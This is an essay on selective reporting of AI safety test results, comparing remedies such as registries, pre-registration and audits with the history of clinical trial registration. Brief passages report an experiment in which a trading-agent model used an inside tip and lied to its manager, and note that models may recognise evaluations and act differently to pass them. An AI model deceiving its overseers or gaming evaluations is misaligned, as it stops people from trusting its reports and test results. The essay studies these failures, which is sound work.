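# Registries, registered reports and mandated disclosure as remedies for selective AI safety reporting

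## How selective reporting hides test results, and what each remedy would show

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. In AI safety testing, it can make a system look safer than its developer found it to be, or more dangerous than the full body of research suggests. Researchers in medicine and psychology faced the problem earlier, and most proposals for AI are modeled on clinical trial reforms: public lists of studies, plans filed in advance, deadlines for reporting results, and inspection by outsiders. How results came to be missing determines which of them each reform would reveal.

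### What a safety evaluation is and where its results appear

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described four kinds. Automated assessments put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. The institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to get a model past its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what people can do with a model's help and with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give a model tools and a long task and record what it does. In one such demonstration, Apollo Research set up a model as a stock trader at a fictional company, told it that insider trading was illegal, sent it messages about looming bankruptcy, and had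 a simulated colleague pass it an inside tip. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and it often lied when its manager asked about the tip.

Even an experiment this small has many settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, the procedure for drawing out the model's abilities, the success criteria, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a real risk. The success criteria matter most for what follows, because a trading agent can't pass or fail until someone has decided how often it may take the tip.

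Developers test their own models, and government institutes, non-profit groups and academics test them too. A failed test can be expensive for the developer because of the commitments it triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safety frameworks that many developers have adopted, which consist largely of if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, the developer must add security measures, restrict deployment and monitor use. Some frameworks also include halting development.

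Test results appear in system cards, research papers and outside evaluators' reports. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. OpenAI's card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), hallucinations, mental health conversations and deception of users. Evaluators' reports sometimes conflict with a developer's card. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute a conclusion in Anthropic's card.

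All of these leave gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations during research, before employees start to use a model, and before its release to outsiders, but a card normally appears only at that release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who let evaluators see non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The AI Safety Institute aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, and held back proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. Readers cannot tell this kind of secrecy from selective reporting, which strictly means withholding results because of what they show. The two will also often coincide, since the findings most sensitive for national security are likely to be the alarming ones.

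### Three faults

Drug trials show most clearly the different ways a result can disappear. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, collected 105 antidepressant trials from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with which companies must register any trial they intend to use to win approval. The FDA had judged 53 of the trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published. Of the other 52, 27 were never published, and ten appeared as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the primary outcome (the one measure named in advance as the test of the main question) with a secondary one that had come out better. Of the remaining 15, five had abstracts that concluded the drug worked anyway, five were reported with a milder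 positive spin, and one, which had no abstract, was described in the article's discussion as showing a "trend for efficacy". Only four of the 77 published trials were plainly reported as showing that the drug had done no better than placebo. In total, 62 of the 77 (81%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only about half of the 105 trials positive.

Each of these losses has its counterpart in AI.

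The simplest form of selective reporting is omission, in which someone runs a test and never publishes the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results. Omission is hard to detect from outside because readers don't know how many tests were run. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat its predecessor on "every prompt injection evaluation we report", which would be true whether Anthropic had run five such evaluations or fifty. This wording doesn't prove that anything is missing, and the same card reports an unfavorable result, that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared. But readers can't tell from the card whether any results were left out, which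 is generally the case with system cards, according to Carro, Burnell and colleagues in *PREP-Eval*.

A result can also mislead when a researcher chooses the measure, the pass mark or the analysis after seeing the data. One example is outcome switching, which means reporting a different main measure from the registered one without saying so. It accounts for some of the ten converted antidepressant trials. AI tests leave a lot of room for such choices. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how a model's safety scores change with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The study listed 29 analytic choices open to the investigator and found that the scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse one. If each choice had only two options, and all could be combined, there would be more than 500 million ways to analyse one experiment. Even an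 honest researcher can produce a misleading result by trying a few versions and keeping the one that seems to make sense.

*Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* defines spin as distorting or misrepresenting results so that they look more positive or more newsworthy. Because spin can aim at newsworthiness, a frightening result can be spun as easily as a comforting one. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Mowshowitz charged that Google's 217-page safety report switched between older Gemini models in its comparisons so that the new model always came out ahead. That is one reader's interpretation, and Google may have had other grounds for its comparisons. Some statements give too little detail to judge whether they are spin. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Meta's public account of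 its weapons-risk tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" and did not specify whether the safeguards had been on or off.

### Twenty tests, fourteen in the card

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on a new model, which passes 14 and fails 6. The system card describes the 14 passes accurately and leaves out the failures. It therefore shows a pass rate of 100% instead of 70% without containing a false sentence. This example makes the remedies easy to compare, but real cards are seldom so one-sided. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with plainly reporting that those models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks.

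A **registry** is a lasting list in which researchers enter studies or evaluations before or when they start them, so that others can notice missing results. A reader who found 20 entries and 14 reported results would know which six were missing, and if four of those concerned biological weapons, she would know that too. She would not know that the model had failed them, since a team may also abandon a test because the software broke. A registry therefore addresses only omission, and only by making the gap visible; somebody still has to look for it and ask about it. The other half of the study by de Vries and colleagues shows the difference a registry makes, because it covers psychotherapy, a field without any equivalent of the FDA's files. The researchers could see that the literature was too positive, since only 12 of 142 abstracts concluded that the therapy had done no better than the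 comparison, although an earlier analysis had counted 49 of the papers as negative. They could not tell which abstracts were at fault without knowing what each trial had originally set out to measure.

**Pre-registration** means filing a dated plan of a study, with its question, method, main measure and analysis, before the results are known. Suppose the plan for one of the 14 passes required the model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the model refused 92% and the card reports a pass against a threshold of 90%. A reader who compared the plan with the card would find the changed criterion and count 13 passes instead of 14. Pre-registration therefore addresses choices made after the results are known. It does not forbid a change of plan, as Carro and colleagues point out, and there may be a good reason for one, but it makes the change visible. It is weaker against omission, because researchers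 can usually keep a filed plan private until they choose to release it. A developer could file 20 plans and release only 14. The date on a plan also doesn't prove that the study came later. Many AI tests are quick to run, so a team could run one in the morning and file the plan that afternoon.

A **registered report** is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the data exist, then publishes whatever the result. If the developer had submitted its 20 tests this way, all 20 results would appear in one article, judged by pass marks that reviewers had seen beforehand. This addresses omission and after-the-fact choices within the study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that it might also reduce spin, because authors whose papers are already accepted feel less pressure to oversell. However, the format covers journal articles, not system cards, and a developer can submit the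 tests it expects to pass and keep the others internal.

**Results reporting** is a duty to post the results of a registered study by a deadline, whether or not a paper appears. The reader now learns that the model passed 14 of the 20 tests and which six it failed, which she could not learn from the registry alone. She can also compare the posted figures with the card's description, which helps somewhat against spin. The duty has a deadline because delay can depend on the result, a pattern that *Reporting bias in medical research* calls time lag bias. A failure posted a year after release is of little use to companies that have already built products on the model. The duty covers only registered tests, so without the list of 20, nobody knows which results are due.

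All four remedies depend on what the developer chose to enter or submit. If it ran a 21st test, disliked the result and never entered it, the registry would still list 20 tests and the posted results would still come to 14 of 20. Somebody would have to examine the company from the inside to find the missing test. Brundage and colleagues define an **audit** as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An outside auditor might find the 21st test in computing logs, internal messages or an interview with the engineer who ran it. An audit can in principle detect all three faults, since the auditor can also compare pass marks with earlier drafts and the card's wording with the internal results.

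How much of this an audit would achieve depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest. They placed the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, an auditor would probably learn of the 21st test only if the company's own documents mentioned it.

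None of these remedies would reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that developers rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and the tests they skipped would not appear in a registry or a log. A full record of 20 tests also would not make the tests good ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some frontier systems can now recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it, so a model might have got several of its 14 passes that way.

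### Twenty teams, one alarming paper

Selective reporting can also manufacture alarm, and no developer need be involved. Suppose that 20 research teams look for some troubling behaviour in a model that does not have it. Each team uses a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, so that when the behaviour is absent a team still has one chance in twenty of "finding" it. A single team correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. If the teams work independently, all 20 find nothing with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them finds the behaviour is therefore

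1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

That team has a striking result and publishes it. The other teams have little to write about and turn to other work. The published paper may contain no mistakes, but it misleads readers because the other teams' results are missing. Checking its code and repeating its calculations would not reveal this.

The 64% figure relies on the strong assumption that the teams' errors are independent. Teams that borrow one another's prompts and scoring code will tend to make the same errors. This lowers the chance of a false alarm below 64%, but when one occurs, several teams may report it and appear to confirm each other. Choosing an analysis after seeing the results makes a false alarm more likely. If every team tries five independent analyses and keeps the most dramatic, each team's false-positive rate rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%, and the chance of at least one false alarm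 among the 20 teams rises to more than 99%. Five analyses of the same data are never fully independent, so the true chance would be lower, though still well above 64%.

The remedies rank differently in this case. Pre-registration would hold each team to one analysis and so bring its error rate back to 5%, but the 64% would remain, since that figure already assumes 20 honest teams running one analysis each. A registry would show readers that 20 tests were registered and only one paper was published. Results reporting would disclose the null results alongside the alarming one, and registered reports would get them into journals, because acceptance would no longer depend on the result. The audit, which was the only way to find the developer's 21st test, is almost useless here because it examines one organisation's records, and up to nineteen organisations have each left one null result unpublished.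 A registry open only to developers' own tests would miss those results as well.

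## Clinical trial registration: the rules and how far sponsors obeyed them

Clinical trials had a public registry several years before most researchers had to use it. The US Congress ordered one in 1997, as *Transparency in ovarian cancer clinical trial results* recounts, and the National Library of Medicine opened it in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. But the 1997 law covered only treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. It did not require sponsors (the companies, universities, hospitals or public bodies responsible for trials) to report results, and it set no specific penalty for those who ignored it. Registration became widespread only after a lawsuit over hidden trials embarrassed the drug industry and the leading medical journals began rejecting unregistered trials.

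### The Paxil trials

SmithKline Beecham, which later merged into GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (sold in the United States as Paxil) on adolescents. It concealed results showing that the drug did not help them and that it increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project. The FDA had approved Paxil only for adults, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other patients, and many gave Paxil to teenagers based on what they could read about it.

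In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, alleging that it had run at least five trials of Paxil in children and adolescents but published only one. His complaint also cited a 1998 internal document advising staff to manage the release of the data to limit commercial damage. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results on a public website. The FDA later required several antidepressants, including Paxil, to carry its strongest warning about suicidal thoughts in young patients.

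Doctors had no complete registry to consult, so it took a prosecutor with access to the company's files to establish that trials were missing.

### The journal editors' rule

Three months after Spitzer sued, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Those members edit the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and other leading journals. Researchers who began a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it before they enrolled the first patient. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes this as a prerequisite for publication in any member journal. Trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005. The entry had to state the question, treatment, primary and secondary outcomes, target number of patients and funding source, among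 other details. The registry had to be free and open to the public, and at the time only ClinicalTrials.gov met the editors' conditions. The editors did not require anyone to post results, and their only penalty was to reject the paper.

Rejection was a strong penalty because companies use favourable articles in prestigious journals to persuade doctors, and academics need them for jobs and grants. Sponsors must also decide whether to register a trial before they know how it will turn out. If a sponsor does not register and the drug works, no leading journal will publish the result, and the sponsor cannot fix this by registering late because the patients have already enrolled. A company that hopes for good results therefore has a reason to register every trial, including those that will fail. Editors could enforce the rule without inspectors because authors had to supply a registration number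 with the manuscript, which an editor could look up in a minute.

Deborah Zarin and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine counted the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before and after the editors' deadline. The total rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 on 20 May 2005 to 22,714 on 11 October. Some of the rise was a one-time rush to register trials already under way, but registrations continued, and in 2007 the editors reported more than 40,000 trials on the registry and over 200 new ones a week. The count had no comparison group, and the Paxil settlement and bills before Congress were also pushing sponsors to register. Even so, the jump came so close to the deadline that the editors' policy very likely contributed to it.

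Many of the new entries were poor. Zarin's team found that companies had left the primary outcome blank in about a quarter of the entries they made in those months, so nobody could tell whether those trials later switched outcomes. The rule also gave sponsors no reason to publish disappointing results. A company could leave its entry on the registry and write nothing, because editors have no power over someone who doesn't submit a paper. The method would have little effect on system cards for the same reason, since developers don't need an editor's consent to publish them.

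### The American law

Congress addressed missing trial results in 2007 with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA). The sponsor of a trial covered by the law must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is the day researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). Each results entry is public on ClinicalTrials.gov and consists mainly of tables showing how many patients started and dropped out, the figures for each primary and secondary outcome, and the harmful events.

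The law originally required results only for products that the FDA had approved. A company that tested a new drug, found that it failed and dropped it did not have to report the results, although such trials are among the most likely to go unreported. In September 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation known as the Final Rule, which took effect on 18 January 2017 and extended the requirement to unapproved products. Sponsors of those products can obtain a certificate that postpones the deadline. The rule also required sponsors to post the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the law also applied to trials from the decade before the Final Rule.

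ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law still exempts most of them, including observational studies, tests of behavioural therapies, early feasibility studies of devices, and phase 1 trials, in which researchers first try a drug on a small number of people. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, as of October 2020, the universities had 1,468 trials on the American registry that were past the 12-month mark and had no results there. The researchers counted only four as breaches of American law. That number is probably too low, because their tracking tool did not yet reflect the court's ruling, but even if it were much higher, most of the missing results would still be legal.

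A sponsor that breaks the law risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, and the FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, adopted a parallel policy for the trials it funds. Scientific American's *US Toughens Rules for Clinical-Trial Transparency* reported that this policy is stricter about phase 1 trials, and the NIH can withdraw money from institutions that ignore it. This gives the NIH the same kind of leverage as the journal editors, who can also refuse researchers something they want.

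### The European rules

In the European Union, a sponsor needs a regulator's permission to start a drug trial. The EU Clinical Trials Register draws its entries from the applications for permission, so a sponsor cannot easily skip registration. Results were harder to secure. In its guidelines, the European Commission told sponsors to post results on the public register within 12 months of a trial's end and set 21 December 2016 as the final date for compliance, but the guidelines carried no fine.

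The EU Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 made the one-year deadline binding law and made sponsors liable to fines set by member states, but it took years to come into force. In 2018 Times Higher Education's *European universities failing to report clinical trial results* predicted that the threat of fines would arrive the following year. The regulation's new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), opened only in 2022, and sponsors did not have to use it for new trials until 2023. The public can read its entries, as they could on the old register.

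### How many results arrived

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, measured how often sponsors reported results once the Final Rule applied in full. Using registry data from March 2018 to September 2019, they identified 4,209 trials whose results were due, excluding any with a certificate of extension. Sponsors had posted results within the one-year deadline for 40.9% of them. InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished* noted that counting late results raised the figure to 64%, leaving about 1,500 trials with no results. The researchers saw no improvement over the period and thought the most likely reason was that regulators did not enforce the law.

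Members of the same Oxford group had already examined the European register in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018). Of 11,531 trials listed as completed, they could establish that results were due for 7,274, and sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of those. Just under 30% of the trials marked as completed gave no completion date, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds*, and some countries still listed finished trials as ongoing. Without a completion date, no one can tell whether a trial's results are overdue, so trials with blank dates were left out of the count, whether or not the sponsor had left them blank deliberately.

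The American figures for 2026 look better at first sight than those of the 2020 study, which found 36% of results missing. In April the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito and his colleagues also run a public website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which lists each trial and sponsor and shows which results are overdue. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, put the tracker's estimate of missing results at 21.5%. The two figures differ partly because it is hard to tell from a registry entry whether the law covers a trial.

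That fall does not show that sponsors have become more punctual. A trial that was overdue in 2019 has had seven more years to report, and it stops counting as missing once it reports, however late. The evidence on timing is mixed. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which Tidmarsh wrote when he directed the FDA's drug centre, describes a study he co-authored in which reporting improved after the Final Rule, particularly for trials with NIH money. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit. A few extremely late studies could account for that average. Still, these drugs had all won approval, so their makers had less to hide than most.

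In a study not yet peer-reviewed, Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, found that about half of European trials did not report to CTIS on time. If that holds up, the new European law has so far produced about the same level of compliance as the old guidelines, even though only the law is backed by fines.

### Companies and universities

Companies obeyed these rules much better than universities did. On the European register in 2018, commercial sponsors had reported 68% of the results they owed, while universities, hospitals, governments and charities had together reported 11%. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, among French trials that ended in 2021, 69% of those with private sponsors had results on a registry within three years, compared with 21% of those with public sponsors. In the United States, universities, hospitals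 and governments were also far more likely than companies to break the rules. Trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail* (2020).

Large companies have a better record of reporting results than universities, even though companies have the stronger motive to hide a bad result. Tidmarsh points to their regulatory affairs departments, whose staff are responsible for meeting deadlines, as a likely reason. In a university, the task often falls to the researcher who ran the trial, who may have moved to another laboratory before writing anything up. TranspariMED considers the lack of career rewards for reporting failed treatments a bigger problem in universities than deliberate concealment.

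Missing results are often a sign of neglect, so counting them doesn't show how many were concealed. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies that suppress unfavourable results "far too often", but the figures he was announcing don't distinguish those companies from disorganised ones. The distinction matters less to doctors than it might seem, because if academics neglect disappointing trials more than successful ones, the published record is biased in the same direction as if they had hidden the disappointing ones on purpose.

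A few public institutions have begun to address their unreported trials. After a report by several French ministries, the Paris public hospitals launched an effort to publish by 2028 the results of every trial they fund. Inserm, the French national institute for medical research, acknowledged that only 40% of its trials had results in a journal or a registry.

### Enforcement

The FDA starts with a private warning, the Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, which asks a sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance and publish it. The sponsor then has 30 days to comply before it can be fined. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices from 2013 to April 2026. The FDA sent the first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

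That first notice went to Acceleron Pharma over a trial of an experimental kidney cancer treatment. The FDA had asked for the results in July 2020 and the company had not supplied them, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Food and Drug Administration Takes First-Ever Enforcement Action*. Acceleron had published its findings behind a journal's paywall in 2019, but it put them on the public registry only after the agency threatened a fine. Ocugen's omission, which drew a notice in 2022, was closer to the kind Congress had in mind. Its eye drug had missed the primary outcomes in a late-stage trial, and the results were not on the registry. The company posted them within the 30 days, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*.

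Notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. In mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed follow-up letters in six of the eight cases, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. In one of these letters, the FDA confirmed that the FADOI Foundation in Rome appeared to have dealt with the problem. The page listed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reported that the FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. If both letters were formal notices, the total has reached at least ten. The agency had earlier warned Duchesnay about a trial of its nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents.

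The threat of a fine therefore has little force. The TrialsTracker team estimates that the US government could have collected more than $120 billion, but that figure assumes a level of enforcement the FDA never attempted. A sponsor becomes liable only if it receives a notice and doesn't comply within 30 days, and by mid-2026 only eight sponsors had received one. A company with an unwelcome result can wait to see whether the agency sends it a notice. The agency probably won't, and if it does, the company can post the result and pay nothing. The journal editors' rule gives sponsors no such second chance, because it requires them to register a trial before it begins.

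The FDA's restraint is partly practical. TranspariMED argues that Congress wrote the law badly, because officials must search each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. The agency has also defended its discretion. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and impose fines. The agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion.

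On 30 March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to check and comply voluntarily. It had searched ClinicalTrials.gov for trials that probably fell under the law, were more than a year past their primary completion date and had no results. TranspariMED believes this was the first time most of the institutions had heard from the FDA about their duty to report results. The agency told Undark that automated email reached more sponsors with the staff it had than case-by-case review could.

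Experts disagree about whether reminders are enough. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, worried that they might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines. DeVito welcomed the messages because he thought that telling sponsors they are late may frighten enough of them into reporting, but he feared that the FDA would not send more.

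Europe provides the best evidence for DeVito's view. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* describes how the EU's drug regulator began to email investigators whose results were missing. The regulator could not punish them, and the duty to report formally rested with their institutions. Reporting still rose substantially, even for very old trials, and it rose most in countries whose own regulators had also sent reminders. Those regulators may have been more diligent in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the emails. But it fits the finding that universities, which mostly neglect results rather than hide them, had the most room to improve. Reminders would presumably have less effect on a company that had withheld a result on purpose.

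### Naming late sponsors

Outsiders have tried to make up for weak enforcement with publicity. The TrialsTracker ranks sponsors by their record and updates its data regularly. The Good Pharma Scorecard, which Jennifer Miller leads at Yale, ranks drug companies on the openness of their research. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a public website that shows how each university medical centre performs on seven registration and reporting practices.

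Publicity has had no clear effect of its own. The TrialsTracker went online in February 2018, so it was naming American sponsors with overdue results throughout the 18 months in which its creators found no improvement. They still recommended public audits of each sponsor as a stopgap until regulators acted. The share of missing results has fallen since then, but the court ruling, the first formal notices and the passage of time could each explain some of the fall. Miller thinks drug companies may even be becoming less open.

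The FDA's messages allow a more direct test of publicly naming sponsors, because the recipients all got the same reminder on the same day. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients through a freedom of information request, check how many of the missing results they have since posted, and publish the names of those that have not. Bruckner expects hundreds of results to appear. His group had urged the FDA to take this approach, so it has a stake in the outcome, but anyone with the list can repeat the count.

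## Clinical trial registration: what it changed in the published evidence

A sponsor can register a trial on time, post its results within a year, and still publish an article that misleads doctors, so compliance rates don't show whether the reforms made the medical literature more truthful. To find out, researchers need a record independent of the authors and journals, such as the FDA's files on new drugs, that shows what each trial was meant to measure and what it found.

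### Antidepressants before the reforms

When a company registers a trial with the FDA, its protocol must state how it will collect and analyse the data. The company must later report results using those methods and submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files as the full record of trials for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline.

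The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive and three as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. De Vries and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger set that includes most of these trials.

Turner and his colleagues also measured how much more effective the drugs appeared in journals than in the full FDA record. They compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (spread) of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.31 in the full FDA record and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of 32%. The drugs still worked better than placebo in the full record.

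Omitting unpublished trials accounts for part of that gap, the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, because the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 by the FDA's own figures. The rest of the rise, from 0.37 to 0.41, came from the way authors wrote up the trials they published.

The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% across all 12 drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the same data, puts the share of unpublished trials at zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 67% for bupropion. A doctor choosing between two antidepressants could therefore have picked the worse one because its maker had published less.

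Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had not submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a register can't make journals publish null results.

### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had tested these drugs in 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and De Vries's larger set included most of those trials. The FDA judged half of the 30 trials positive, almost exactly the share among the older drugs, so any change in the published record reflects a change in reporting rather than in how often the drugs succeeded.

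All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journals also exaggerated the effect size less than before. They reported 0.29 against 0.24 in the FDA's data, which is about 21% too high, down from 32%. For doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave 0.33. This match is only limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies had little reason to hide those results.

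Eight negative trials were still either unpublished or published in a way that made them look positive. Six were never published, five of vilazodone and one of desvenlafaxine. Two more trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them and used a different method from the planned one to account for patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant. The article mentioned that each trial had failed on its own on the fifth page of the results, but not in the abstract. When Turner and his colleagues pooled the two trials by the planned method, they found no significant benefit.

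The makers of desvenlafaxine and vilazodone, the two drugs approved first, accurately reported only two of their ten negative trials, not far above the rate before the reforms. The makers of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, both approved in 2013, accurately reported all five of theirs. Four drugs are too few to tell whether the reforms took a few years to work or two companies simply had better reporting habits than the other two.

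The list of trials in the 2022 paper bears more directly on registration. It gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published, although two appeared in the misleading joint article. Six of the eight trials without a listed number were never published. This pattern would arise if registration forced companies to publish, but also if companies registered only the trials they already meant to publish.

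Turner and colleagues think that the registration rules probably played a major role, but concede that lawsuits, public rankings of drug companies and a run of critical papers about antidepressants, including their own 2008 study, might have brought much of the improvement anyway. To support their view, they also cite research on other drugs, including a study that found less publication bias for heart and diabetes drugs approved after the 2007 reporting law than before it. That study covered only "pivotal" trials, and because trials often receive that label after they have succeeded, the study would have missed many failed ones.

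### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

A much larger change appears in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, each costing more than $500,000 a year and funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Few trials of that size go unpublished, so unpublished trials could not distort the count much.

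Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin suggest that earlier investigators could measure many outcomes and then present whichever had improved as the main result. Registering a primary outcome removes that choice. In support, they point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, nearly half of the later trials might have counted as successes, close to the old rate.

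This before-and-after comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, because every later trial had registered and no earlier trial had. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for new treatments to add. The NHLBI had also become more involved, participating directly in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), and 92% of the later trials had industry money or donated drugs, which should have favoured positive results. But they state that their design does not establish causation.

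Differences in what the trials measured explain little of the fall in positive results, according to a rough check using the paper's tables. About half of the earlier trials measured outcomes on which a benefit may be easier to show, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. But among trials that counted deaths or clinical events, seven of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

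The dates of the trials are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Investigators registered them before publishing, but most must already have been under way at registration. Only one of those 18 found a benefit, so positive results had become rare even among trials designed before the registry existed. Registration may still have restrained investigators when they wrote up their results, but it can't have influenced how they planned these trials.

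The share of null results can also change while the rules stay the same. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials that four leading journals published between 2010 and 2025, well after registration became compulsory there. The share with null results rose from 60% in the first six years to 75% in the last five, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period contains only five trials, so the rise in null results may be noise. Either way, a run of null results does not prove that authors have become more honest.

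### Switched outcomes

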